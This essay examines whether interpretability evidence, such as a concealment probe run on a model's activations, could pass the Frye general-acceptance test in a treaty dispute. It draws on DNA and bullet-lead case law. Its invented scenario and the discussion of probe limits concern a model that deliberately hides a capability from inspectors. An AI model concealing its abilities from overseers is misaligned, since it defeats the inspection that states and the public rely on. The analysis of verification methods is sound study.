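# Can AI interpretability methods meet a general acceptance test while the field keeps changing them?

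## The general acceptance test and what interpretability methods measure

American courts that apply the general acceptance test, usually called the Frye test, admit expert evidence only if the expert's method is generally accepted in its field. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Both matter when one party to an agreement on AI accuses another of breaking it and offers a reading of a model's internals as proof. Whoever makes the breach finding (the formal decision that a party has violated the agreement) must then decide whether the reading counts as evidence.

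### The blood pressure test in Frye v. United States

The rule comes from a murder case in Washington, D.C. Before James Alphonso Frye's trial, a psychologist gave him a lie-detection test based on blood pressure, and the defence offered the psychologist as a witness to tell the jury the result. The court's opinion doesn't name the psychologist, but the historian Jill Lepore's essay *On Evidence* identifies him as William Moulton Marston, who had begun studying blood pressure and lying for an undergraduate thesis at Harvard. The trial judge refused to hear the testimony, and refused again when the defence proposed running the test in front of the jury. Frye was convicted of second-degree murder. He appealed only on the exclusion of the testimony, and lost.

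Writing for the appeal court in *Frye v. United States*, Van Orsdel (1923) summarised the theory that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that this effort raises blood pressure. Its supporters knew that an honest person might also be frightened, but they held that such a person's blood pressure starts high and drifts down, while a liar's climbs as the questions approach the sensitive point.

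The appeal judges did not hold that this was false. They asked about the test's standing among scientists, not how often it gave a wrong answer. Van Orsdel wrote that a principle passes through a "twilight zone" between experiment and demonstration, and that a court should admit testimony based on it only once it has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The judges thought the blood pressure test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. A century later, in *State v. Michael Olenowski*, the Chief Justice of New Jersey, Rabner (2023), remarked that the reasoning takes up one paragraph and cites no legal authority.

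The defence sought to introduce this evidence. The rule works against whichever side brings the unfamiliar method, so a state that uses the rule to exclude an inspector's findings may later have its own rebuttal excluded.

A Pennsylvania judge applying Frye may consider only whether the expert reached an opinion by methods that the relevant experts generally accept, according to Justice Wecht's concurring opinion (2020) in an appeal by the chemical company BASF. In New Jersey, where criminal courts used the test until 2023, the side offering the evidence had to show general acceptance. It could do so through expert testimony, scientific and legal writings, or earlier court decisions. It did not have to show that scientists were unanimous or that the method never failed, but Rabner quotes an earlier ruling that set a high standard, asking for "prolonged, controlled, consistent, and validated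 experience".

Fewer courts use the test than once did. In 1993 the US Supreme Court's Daubert decision replaced it in the federal courts with a rule under which the judge examines reliability directly and general acceptance is only one factor. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual for federal judges, explains that under Frye a judge could more or less "count heads" among scientists, while since Daubert the judge has had to understand the science well enough to assess it. Most states have made a similar change. The District of Columbia, where the test began, gave it up in 2016, Florida in 2019 and Maryland in 2020.

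The National Civil Justice Institute's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2023) lists seven states that still used Frye or a close variant in July 2023: California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Washington. Alabama probably still uses Frye in a few classes of case, such as juvenile and child support proceedings.

Frye is domestic American law and binds no international tribunal. It matters to an AI agreement if the drafters borrow its standard for their clause on evidence, or if an accused state invokes it as a measure of fair proof. The second seems likely whatever the drafters do, since "your method is not accepted science" is an obvious argument for an accused state to make.

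### Activations, neurons and features

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of stages, or layers, before it produces the next word. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes in these layers. A neuron is a hidden unit whose value is one of the numbers in those lists.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes an easily readable neuron. Its value would be large whenever the model reads the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing that value by hand would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Altering an internal value on purpose to see whether the behaviour changes is called a causal intervention. Without it, the researcher knows only that the value rises when the word appears, and the model might not use that value.

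Few neurons respond to only one concept, and many respond strongly to several that people would consider unrelated. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features instead of interpreting single neurons. A feature is something they take to represent one concept, either a direction in the activations (in practice, a fixed combination of many neurons) or an entry in a learned dictionary.

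A model with only two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the feature for "concealing something" is a mix of 0.6 of the first neuron and 0.8 of the second. After the model reads a certain transcript, the neurons have the values 5 and 2.5. The concealment score is then

0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5.

If the inspector has set the pass mark at 4, the transcript gets a flag.

To test whether the feature affects the model's output, the inspector can remove it. Five units of the mix amount to 3 on the first neuron and 4 on the second. Subtracting them leaves 2 and −1.5, and the score falls to 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0. The inspector then lets the model continue from the altered values. Suppose the model had denied being able to do some task in 90 of 100 runs. If the denials drop to 20, the feature was helping to produce them. If they stay at 90, either the score rose alongside the denials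 without causing them, or some other part of the model compensated for the removal.

The same two neurons also show how the method can produce a false positive, wrongly flagging an honest model. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third concept must overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose that "refusing a dangerous request" lies along the first neuron alone. A transcript with a strong, open refusal and no concealment might give the values 8 and 0. The concealment score is then 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which is over the pass mark. This false positive is the counterpart of the truthful but frightened witness in Frye. Real models have thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves more room to keep concepts apart, but they also have far more concepts to store.

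### What the main methods produce

Four kinds of tool come up repeatedly in arguments about AI evidence, and each gives an inspector something different to bring to a hearing.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. It produces a score or a yes-or-no label for that property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It produces a list of the entries active at a given moment, with their strengths. A circuit tracer produces a graph of the internal steps that led the model to one piece of output, typically a word or part of a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which produces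 a description of an activation in ordinary English.

The NLA's output looks much like testimony. An NLA is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Anthropic, whose researchers developed it, scores the pair on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the entries in an SAE's dictionary get their labels afterwards, when someone inspects them, whereas an NLA has no such dictionary and uses English instead. A tribunal would thus receive numbers with labels that people had attached from an SAE, and a finished sentence from an NLA. The sentence is easier to read, but that doesn't make it better evidence, because the training score measures whether the text is good enough to rebuild the activation, not whether it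 is true, which is what a judge wants to know.

These outputs also support claims of different strength. Barez and colleagues place the methods on a range from correlational to causal. Probing can show where in a model some information sits, while the more detailed mechanistic methods aim to show how the model's computations produce its behaviour. They write that a probe may detect deceptive reasoning, but that researchers still need targeted interventions to check whether the detection is a false alarm, and further work to learn why the model deceives.

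### An invented dispute

Suppose a treaty forbids any party to deploy a model that deliberately conceals a capability from inspectors. Inspectors with access to the internals of one state's model run a "concealment" probe on 10,000 transcripts, and it flags 120 of them. They allege a breach. The state replies that the method is not generally accepted, so the flags are not evidence of anything.

The inspectors have a good reason to look inside the model. A behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot confirm that the capability is absent. A model that successfully hides a skill gives the same answers as one that lacks it, so for a treaty that prohibits concealment, the model's outputs may be the least informative evidence. The defence in Frye similarly wanted the blood pressure reading to give the jury evidence that the defendant's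 words could not.

The flags are still far from showing what the treaty describes, which is a model that *deliberately* conceals a *capability*. A flag means that the activations on a transcript resembled those that the probe's makers had labelled as concealment during training. The inspectors would have to show that the flagged transcripts contain concealment and not something similar, such as an open refusal, and that the model concealed a capability rather than, say, a confidential instruction from a user. They would also have to explain what "deliberately" means for a model. And someone would have to measure how often the probe flags transcripts that are known to be innocent before a tribunal could conclude much from the figure of 120. The accused state does not address any of these questions directly in its objection, and argues instead that the tribunal should never reach them.

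The leading cases on the general acceptance test offer no precedent for interpretability evidence. Frye was about blood pressure, and the New Jersey decision of 2023 was about a twelve-step routine that police officers use to recognise drivers on drugs. A court, treaty body or regulator may still have ruled on interpretability evidence, so counsel in a real dispute would have to search for such a ruling before arguing from general principles. If there were none, the tribunal would still have to decide. Frye's lawyers told the appeal court that they had found no case directly in point, and the court made a rule anyway.

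### A test for settled fields

The Frye test suits a method that starts as an experiment, which specialists try for some years until they more or less agree about it. The court then only has to find out whether they agree. Interpretability has not followed this course so far. According to Barez and colleagues' history, researchers in the mid-2010s were still inspecting individual neurons by hand. Work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. In 2020, researchers began a programme to describe networks as circuits of connected features, and by mid-2024 SAEs were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Studies that traced circuits in large language models appeared in 2023 and 2025, and the NLA arrived in May 2026. The survey describes the field's scope and standards as "still evolving", and cites recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others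 can reproduce and could prove wrong.

Given that history, requiring "prolonged" and "validated" experience creates a problem. The longer a tribunal waits for agreement about a tool, the more likely it is that researchers have moved on to another one, and that nobody tried the old tool on the kind of model in dispute. Rabner gave the difficulty of applying Frye to novel areas as one reason for abandoning it, and repeated an Alaska court's complaint that the test excludes reliable methods that are too new to have won acceptance and admits accepted methods that would not survive close scrutiny. Both errors seem more likely than usual in a field that changes quickly.

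Still, the accused state's objection is weaker than the pace of change suggests, at least against probes. New interpretability methods have mostly not replaced the old ones. Probes are about a decade old, and Barez and colleagues count them among the field's most widely used tools. Researchers mostly use them to find out whether a network contains some piece of information and where. The inspectors want to use one to establish that a state broke a treaty, and specialists who are content with the usual use may well object to this one.

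## Deciding what has to be accepted, and by whom

In Frye, Van Orsdel required general acceptance of "the thing from which the deduction is made", but he didn't explain how broadly to describe that thing or who had to accept it. In the dispute over the 120 flagged transcripts, a researcher might agree that probes find information inside a network, doubt that they find deception, and be unaware of the inspectors' probe. Whether that researcher "accepts the method" depends on whether the tribunal asks about probes in general, probes for deception, or the inspectors' probe. The researcher's answer may also count for little if they work for the company that built the model.

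### The blood on the watch in People v. Castro

A 1989 New York murder case shows how much depends on the description of what has to be accepted. Someone had stabbed a woman and her two-year-old daughter to death. Detectives saw what looked like blood on a suspect's wristwatch, and he told them it was his own. The prosecution wanted to use DNA tests, then new to the courts, to prove it was the woman's. The hearing on whether a jury could see those tests lasted twelve weeks, and its transcript ran to about 5,000 pages.

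In *People v. Castro*, the trial judge, Sheindlin, divided the question into three: whether scientists accept the theory that DNA can identify people, whether they accept techniques for doing it, and whether the laboratory, Lifecodes, properly carried out those techniques on these samples. Everyone accepted the theory. Sheindlin found that scientists accepted the techniques too, because laboratories had used them for years in diagnosis and research, but he saw that they are harder to apply to samples from crime scenes. A clinic that spoils a test can take more blood from the patient, whereas a bloodstain may be too small to test twice and may contain bacterial DNA.

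Lifecodes's own work was flawed. In one test the victim's blood produced three bands on the film, and the blood from the watch produced five. If the two extra bands were human DNA, the blood on the watch came from someone else. The proposed explanation was bacterial contamination, but tests for such contamination showed no bands at those positions, and Lifecodes never repeated the original test to see whether the extra bands reappeared. It also used one rule to declare a match and another to calculate how rare the match was. Two scientists who had testified for the prosecution returned as defence witnesses and called the test inconclusive.

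Sheindlin ruled that the jury could not hear about the alleged match. But he allowed the same laboratory's finding that the blood was not the defendant's, since it is simpler to show that two samples differ than that they match, and none of the experts disputed it. The defendant later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was the victim's, so the match was apparently correct even though the laboratory had not shown it.

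Sheindlin required general acceptance only for the theory and the techniques. He treated the laboratory's performance separately, as something the judge checks before trial, and quoted the legal scholar Giannelli's complaint that the Frye test "obscures critical problems in the use of a particular technique". A later opinion, *People v. Keene*, presents Castro alongside a scheme from a 1980 article by Giannelli, which has much the same three parts but puts all of them under Frye. The difference matters for AI because no field can "generally accept" a piece of work that one laboratory did last month for one case.

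### Principle, technique and fitted tool

The same division works for interpretability. A fitted tool, the probe produced by training on one particular model, takes the place of the laboratory's tests on the watch.

| Level | DNA evidence in Castro | The inspectors' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | DNA differs between people and can identify them | Activations carry some concepts in a form that people can read |
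| Technique | Sorting and marking DNA fragments, with stated controls | A linear probe, with stated controls |
| Fitted tool (in Castro, the tests themselves) | Lifecodes's tests on the watch | This concealment probe, on this model, with this pass mark |

A linear probe is a weighted sum of neuron values, like the two-neuron concealment score. The controls are checks whose right answers the inspectors already know. For example, they might run the probe on transcripts that contain an open refusal and no concealment, or on honest transcripts of a kind absent from its training data.

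If the tribunal asks only about the principle, the inspectors could probably show general acceptance quickly, because everyday work with probes already relies on it. Acceptance of the technique is harder to show, because the tribunal would have to look at how well linear probes detect concealment in particular.

The fitted tool may fail even if the inspectors win on both. Suppose they trained their probe on an earlier version of the state's model, which the state retrained before the inspection. On the earlier version, the probe flagged 10 of 2,000 transcripts known to be innocent, or 0.5%. At that rate they would expect about 50 false flags among the 10,000 transcripts in dispute, so 120 flags look bad for the state. But nobody has measured the false-flag rate on the retrained model. If retraining changed the activations enough to raise it to 1.2%, innocent transcripts alone would account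 for all 120 flags.

The state's objection that "the method is not generally accepted" is therefore too vague to rule on. A tribunal should first ask which of the three the state means.

### How broadly to put the question

The inspectors will want the tribunal to ask whether the general principle is accepted, and they have a respectable argument. Specialists form views about kinds of method, so they have no collective view of a probe recently fitted to one state's model, and probably never will. A rule that required acceptance of the fitted tool would exclude all interpretability evidence, however good. A ruling on the principle would also still apply when a new model arrives. According to LexPlug's *People v. Wesley*, a brief on a 1994 DNA case, New York's highest court separated the acceptance of a theory from challenges to a laboratory's specific procedures, and left the jury to weigh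 those challenges. A treaty tribunal will usually have no jury, but its members could weigh such challenges themselves.

But almost anything passes if the question is broad enough. Fahey (2020), in *People v Williams*, dealt with an attempt to take advantage of this. New York City's medical examiner had tested tiny traces of DNA on a gun using 31 copying cycles instead of the usual 28, then analyzed the results with the office's own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The program calculated that the mixture was millions of times more likely to include the defendant's DNA than to come from two strangers. The prosecution argued that neither step was new, because the copying process was standard and the program only combined familiar formulas.

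Fahey, writing for four of the court's seven judges, rejected both arguments. The defence had produced expert evidence that the extra cycles make the test more sensitive and may also make it inaccurate, so three more cycles could matter a good deal. He also did not think that accepted formulas were enough to make the program accepted. The judges did not rule that either method was unacceptable. They found that the trial judge was wrong to admit the evidence without a hearing, but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

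Chief Judge DiFiore, writing separately in the same case, raised a problem that inspectors of AI models are likely to meet often. The examiner's studies appeared to cover samples down to 25 picograms (trillionths of a gram), but the swab from the trigger had yielded only 17.2. Even if scientists accepted the technique within the tested range, this sample seemed to lie outside it.

The range of a technique may depend on behaviour as well as quantity. *People v. Kelly* (Richardson, 1976) describes a 1974 California decision on voiceprints, which are charts of the sounds in a person's speech. The judges refused to admit voiceprint evidence where the speaker might have disguised his voice or imitated someone else's. A treaty against concealment raises the same difficulty for inspectors' probes. Specialists might trust a probe on ordinary models without knowing whether it works on one that is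 hiding something, which is where the inspectors need it.

Asking a specific question is useful because errors tend to go unnoticed in the details. The drawback is that an accused state can always find one more detail that no scientist has endorsed.

Following Castro, the tribunal can require general acceptance of the technique, defined to include its controls and tested range, and then examine the fitted tool on evidence without asking whether the field accepts it. Richardson likewise required the side offering a new technique to show that the experts had followed correct procedures in the case at hand. That requirement can decide the outcome by itself. In the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Venegas*, a DNA conviction was overturned because of the procedures used to calculate the chance of a random match, not because the technique lacked general acceptance.

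Examining the fitted tool requires extensive records. Sheindlin wanted the side offering DNA evidence to hand over its films, laboratory notebooks, quality-control results, matching rule and population data, and a list of every contaminant and error it had observed. The equivalent for a probe would be the training transcripts and their labels, the code, the results on innocent transcripts, every run including the failed ones, and a record of when the inspectors chose the pass mark. The timing matters because inspectors who choose the pass mark after seeing the scores can produce almost any number of flags they like.

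### Witnesses with a stake in the method

Kelly is also the leading California case on who may testify that a field accepts a method. The trial judge convicted Robert Kelly of extortion over threatening telephone calls. The main evidence came from Lieutenant Ernest Nash of the Michigan State Police, who had compared voiceprints and concluded that the caller was Kelly. Nash was also the only witness who testified about whether scientists accepted voiceprints.

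Writing for a unanimous court, Richardson reversed the conviction. He doubted that one witness could represent a scientific community, and wanted to hear from a cross-section of it, including any scientists who opposed the technique. He also doubted Nash's impartiality, because Nash headed his force's voice identification unit, belonged to several organisations that promoted voiceprints, and had "virtually built his career" on their reliability. Nor did he think that Nash, a skilled technician without a degree, was qualified to report what scientists believed. Nash had been careful to describe only the views of people who did voiceprint work, and he admitted that most of them worked for government agencies.

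A tribunal that defines the field as "people who use this tool" will get the same kind of answer, because a method's users are mostly people who already believe in it. Richardson conceded that acceptance by the scientists most familiar with a technique might satisfy Frye, but they had to be scientists, and he wanted the court to learn about the sceptics too. He cited a suggestion that a judge who hears only from supporters should call the opponents as court-appointed experts.

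In Williams, the medical examiner's office had written the program, kept it to itself and was its only user. Fahey called this "an invitation to bias" and asked for support from people with no professional interest in the program's acceptance. A state subcommittee of DNA scientists had approved it, but he considered this an "insular endorsement" that could count as some evidence at a hearing but could not replace wider scrutiny. He was also unimpressed by the roughly ten trial rulings in favour of the copying technique, because they all rested on one questionable decision.

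Two years later the same court accepted TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely it is that a given person contributed to a mixture of DNA. Its developer, Mark Perlin, had taken part in most of the studies supporting it, ran the company that owned it, and kept its source code secret. In that case, the state police laboratory had estimated a 1 in 1,088 chance that a random person's DNA would fit the mixture on a murdered man's collar. TrueAllele calculated that the defendant was 170 quintillion times more likely than an unrelated Black person to have contributed to that mixture.

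DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, held for the majority that Perlin's involvement did not rule out general acceptance. Laboratories had independently conducted four of the roughly 25 validation studies. Perlin had disclosed his interest to the journals, the federal standards institute had used the program for its reference materials, and the defendant had called no expert at the hearing. DiFiore contrasted this with the program in Williams, which only one office used and no unbiased scientists had reviewed. She also did not think the court needed the source code, since the studies had tested the program on samples whose contributors were known.

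Three of the seven judges disagreed, and voted to uphold the conviction only because the other evidence was strong. Judge Rivera, who wrote for them, thought that disclosing a financial interest does not remove it. She gave little weight even to the state police laboratory's studies, because the laboratory had already put time and money into adopting TrueAllele. She also noted that the program had gone through 25 versions since 1999, that Perlin's team had made no effort to keep the old ones, and that only one of his published studies identified the version it tested. Published tests of an AI probe raise the same concern about which version was tested.

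Part of this disagreement was about how broadly to frame the question. DiFiore looked mainly at the general approach to DNA mixtures. Rivera thought it was a close question whether scientists accepted that approach, but not at all close whether they accepted TrueAllele itself.

The two decisions are difficult to apply together. Wakefield had a fuller record, including a hearing, but the four judges who sat on both cases divided the same way each time. DiFiore and Garcia, who had wanted to give official approval more weight in Williams, were in the minority on that point then and in the majority in 2022, while Rivera and Wilson moved from the majority to the minority. The change in the court's membership may explain the different outcomes as much as the evidence does. If a treaty adopts "general acceptance" without defining the community whose acceptance counts, a state that wants to exclude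 an inspector's tool will cite Williams, and the inspectors will cite Wakefield.

### How much dissent is too much

New York doesn't require unanimity, but Fahey wrote that the side offering the evidence must show a consensus. He added that "some support" for an expert's opinion is not enough. In Williams, a "marked conflict" among scientists over the copying technique was one reason the trial judge should have held a hearing. The judges don't specify in any of these opinions what share of a field may object.

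Judges have drawn different conclusions from similar disagreements. Richardson recounts a Massachusetts appeal in which the majority admitted voiceprints despite some scientists' serious reservations, but the dissenters thought those reservations ruled out general acceptance. In Castro, two prominent defence experts, Eric Lander and Lorraine Flaherty, testified that DNA identification would be reliable in about six months. The judge, Sheindlin, found that it was already accepted. He reasoned that it must already be reliable if the experts expected it to be reliable in six months without proposing any new test or procedure.

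That reasoning is slightly too simple, because laboratories may need the six months to start using the procedures properly. Still, Sheindlin was right to look at what the dissenters objected to, and a tribunal could do the same with interpretability. If critics object that the inspectors skipped a control, the inspectors can run it and answer them. Other critics may object that no probe can distinguish concealment from an open refusal. If a sizeable part of the field holds that view, the technique is hard to call accepted for this purpose, even if most researchers use probes every day.

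### Researchers who work for the companies in dispute

In the New York and California cases, most of the people with a stake in the method were promoting it. In an AI dispute, people with a stake will probably be on both sides. Researchers at the accused state's leading developer have a reason to call the inspectors' probe unreliable, and researchers at a rival have a reason to vouch for it. If both groups belong to "the relevant community", a fairly small number of company employees could create the "marked conflict" that keeps the evidence out.

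AI companies are clearly central to interpretability research, though there seems to be no published count of how much of it they produce. The natural-language autoencoder, for example, came from Anthropic. Even organisations outside these companies may not be fully independent of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that are to assess its models from inside the company. One is Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will place researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair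 reading.

Goodfire also has backing from Anthropic, and OpenAI looked into buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that during the talks Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work of a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. None of this makes Goodfire's findings wrong, but in a dispute over an OpenAI model, its researchers, like Lieutenant Nash, would know more than almost anyone else and have a large stake in the answer.

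Two of the other organisations have terms that a judge would find less troubling. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises six weeks of on-site work, with findings for both OpenAI and the public. But both pilots mostly concern how models behave and how OpenAI tests them, so neither is likely to settle whether a method for reading activations is sound.

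A tribunal could adopt an existing standard of independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with those organisations, or make payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the Forum's more detailed rules do not cover recent employment or pending job offers, and cannot deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. The last problem would be awkward for a treaty body, because its inspectors may need the accused state's cooperation again.

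Strict independence also has a drawback, because outsiders often lack the access they need to judge a method. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which don't show the activations. University researchers can test a technique thoroughly on models whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that define a model), but they can't check a probe fitted to a model whose weights are private.

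This is another reason to require general acceptance only of the technique. The tribunal can ask scientists with no stake in the dispute whether they accept the technique, but only the inspectors who built the fitted tool and the developer whose model it flagged could answer that question about the tool. To check the tool, the tribunal would do better to appoint its own expert, and the state would have to give that expert access to the model.

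## Telling an improved method from a discredited one

DNA typing shows that a field can keep replacing its tools and still generally accept them, though an accused state might argue otherwise. In the ten years after Castro, scientists twice changed the recommended way of calculating how rare a match is and also replaced the laboratory technique, yet DNA evidence was better established at the end of the decade. But a change can also mean that a method has failed. The FBI compared the lead in bullets for about four decades, then stopped because nobody could tell a jury how much weight to give a match.

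Whether a method has been improved or discredited matters under the general acceptance test. The Supreme Court of California explained in Venegas that once a published appeal decision has upheld a technique, trial judges can rely on that decision unless scientific opinion has "materially changed". A newer version of the technique is not such a change by itself. O'Donohue and Gupta (2025), in *Admitting Science*, give the example of exploratory surgery, which became obsolete when doctors got better scanners. Surgeons had still been able to see what was there by opening a patient up.

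### The quarrel over DNA statistics

Two American companies were selling DNA typing by 1987, and the FBI began offering it in 1988. Thompson (1993) writes in *Evaluating the Admissibility of New Genetic Identification Tests* that the tests met almost no opposition at first. Critics later challenged the laboratories' controls, the rules for declaring a match, and the calculation of how rare a matching profile was, but not the theory or the basic laboratory technique. The Castro case had exposed the first two problems. The third took longer to settle because the population data needed for the calculation were still sparse.

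Laboratories measured DNA at several places, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, one from each parent. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), the first of two reports by expert committees, works through an example. Suppose that a person has two different variants at one locus, with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 in the population. Either parent could have supplied either variant, so the frequency of the pair is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the pairs at three other loci have frequencies of 0.01, 0.32 and 0.02, the "product rule" multiplies all four:

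0.42 × 0.01 × 0.32 × 0.02 ≈ 0.000027, or about 1 in 37,000.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the variants are independent. Some population geneticists doubted that they were, because people tend to have children within their own ethnic group. Someone with one variant common among Italians is more likely to be of Italian descent, and so to have other variants common among Italians. The committee gave a deliberately extreme example, a variant with a frequency of 1% in the general population and 20% in one subgroup. The product rule would put the chance of having two copies at 1 in 10,000, but the chance within the subgroup would be 1 in 25.

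Other geneticists thought real populations were too mixed for this to matter much. Without trying to decide who was right, the committee proposed a "ceiling principle" that would be safe either way: sample 15 to 20 distinct populations and use each variant's highest frequency in any of them, or 5% if that is higher. Until someone had collected the samples, laboratories were to use existing data and a minimum of 10%.

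Even under the 10% rule, DNA evidence remained very strong. If a person has two different variants at a locus, and each is counted at 10%, the frequency of the pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. Over four such loci, the combined frequency is 0.02⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million.

Judges had to rule while the scientists were still arguing. Thompson lists ten appeal decisions from 1989 to 1993 that held DNA evidence inadmissible. In one, the California case *People v. Barney* (1992), the judges accepted the laboratory technique but not the product rule.

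The two sides then moved closer together. In 1994 Eric Lander, who had testified for the defence in Castro, wrote a joint article in *Nature* with Bruce Budowle, one of the main designers of the FBI's DNA programme. BioWorld (1994) reports that they declared the DNA wars over. Roeder's review for statisticians, *DNA Fingerprinting* (1994), argued that people's DNA varies so much that small errors in the assumptions rarely matter. A second National Research Council committee, which wrote *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), had far more population data. It dropped both ceilings and recommended formulas that allow for subgroups directly. The committee expected subgroup differences in virtually every population, but thought that many would be too small to matter in practice.

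Some geneticists still disagreed. Sawyer, Podelski and colleagues (1996) complained in *DNA Fingerprinting Loci Do Show Population Differences* that Budowle's group had dismissed evidence of such differences without any rigorous statistical test. In *People v. Soto* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that population geneticists generally accepted the product rule without any ceiling. The same formula had failed in *Barney*, but by the time of *Soto* scientists knew much more about the populations it described.

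The laboratory technique changed too. Laboratories originally cut DNA with enzymes and measured the lengths of the fragments. This could take six weeks, usually needed radioactive materials, and was too imprecise to distinguish very similar patterns. By the end of the 1990s, forensic laboratories were replacing it with analysis of short tandem repeats, places where a short sequence of DNA letters repeats, perhaps 12 times in one person and 15 in another. The laboratory copies the region chemically and works out the number of repeats, so the result is normally a whole number rather than an estimate of length.

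The first committee had predicted that other methods would probably replace the ones it described, and it warned against letting any of them become "locked in" too early. But it wrote that it is meaningless to call DNA typing reliable without naming a method. Each new method needed its own testing, even though the principle behind all of them stayed the same.

### Bullets from the same pot of lead

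FBI chemists used comparative bullet-lead analysis when the police had no gun or a bullet was too mangled to compare the scratches on it. They measured small amounts of other elements in the lead, such as antimony, copper and arsenic. If a bullet from the crime scene and one from a suspect's cartridge were too similar to tell apart, the chemist testified that they probably came from the same source.

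Bullet-lead analysis looked settled for a long time. Courts had admitted it since at least 1974. In a 2015 ruling that Duke Law quotes, the US Supreme Court said that its validity was "widely accepted" in 1995 and that courts regularly admitted it until 2003. In the early 1990s, when several appeal courts were excluding DNA evidence, courts were admitting bullet-lead evidence with little difficulty. A tribunal that judged the two methods by how much scientists were arguing about them would have preferred bullet-lead analysis, the one that was later discredited.

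Little of that acceptance came from testing. In *Clemons v. State* (2006), prosecutors cited earlier rulings, but the Maryland Court of Appeals found that none had examined whether the science met the Frye or Daubert standard. In one of them, from Massachusetts, nobody had objected to the evidence, and in another a New Jersey court had simply stated that the method was accepted. The court in Soto also relied partly on earlier rulings, citing "the clear weight of nationwide judicial authority", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA Use Gets More Court Acceptance*. Such rulings are good evidence only if somebody challenged the science in those cases.

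The FBI asked for an outside review in 2002, after challenges in court. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004), found nothing wrong with the chemistry. The FBI measured seven elements with the best instrument available for the job.

The committee did criticize a statistical procedure called chaining. Suppose the instrument can't separate two bullets whose antimony readings differ by less than 2 units, and four bullets read 10, 11.5, 13 and 14.5. Each is indistinguishable from the next, so chaining puts all four in one group, even though the instrument can tell the first from the last. The committee came to believe that FBI chemists had switched from chaining to a procedure they hadn't written down.

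Better statistics could fix that. The more serious problem was that the committee had no way to calculate how strongly a match pointed to a suspect. One uniform batch of lead can produce as few as 12,000 small-calibre bullets or as many as 35 million, and a single box can contain bullets from 14 different groups. Separate batches can also come out alike, and nobody knew how often. The committee also could not find out where the bullets from a batch were sold. It would let a chemist say that a match made it more likely that two bullets came from the same batch, but not that a bullet came from a particular box.

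The FBI stopped its bullet lead tests while it studied the report. In *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies*, the laboratory's own account, LeBeau (2013) writes that the laboratory carried out every recommendation and validated a revised procedure, but still dropped the tests in 2005. Sniffen (2005), in *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests*, quotes the main reason, that neither scientists nor manufacturers could "definitively attest to the significance" of a match. LeBeau adds that the recommended statistical techniques conflicted with one another and that the press had begun to call the tests "junk science".

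The FBI still officially considered the method's foundation valid and its old laboratory reports correct. But when it later reviewed 232 transcripts of testimony, it judged the testimony inappropriate in 150 of them. In those cases the chemist had linked a bullet to a single box, otherwise exaggerated what a match meant, or failed to mention that many unrelated bullets would match too.

The *Clemons* trial shows how this worked in practice. In January 2002 someone shot Kenya Bryant dead outside his home in Maryland. An FBI chemist, Charles Peters, testified that two fragments from the body each matched a cartridge police had found in a car in which Gemar Clemons was a passenger. He said a match narrowed nine billion bullets down to tens of thousands, and that the first matching pair had likely come from the same pot of lead.

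William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist who testified for the defence, accepted the chemical analysis. He compared the conclusion drawn from it to finding the same levels of sodium, potassium and iron in two people's blood and claiming that they have the same parents.

The jury convicted Clemons. In April 2006, seven months after the FBI stopped doing the tests, the Maryland Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. It applied Frye and held that the "conclusory aspects" of the method, meaning the conclusions experts drew from the measurements, were not generally accepted.

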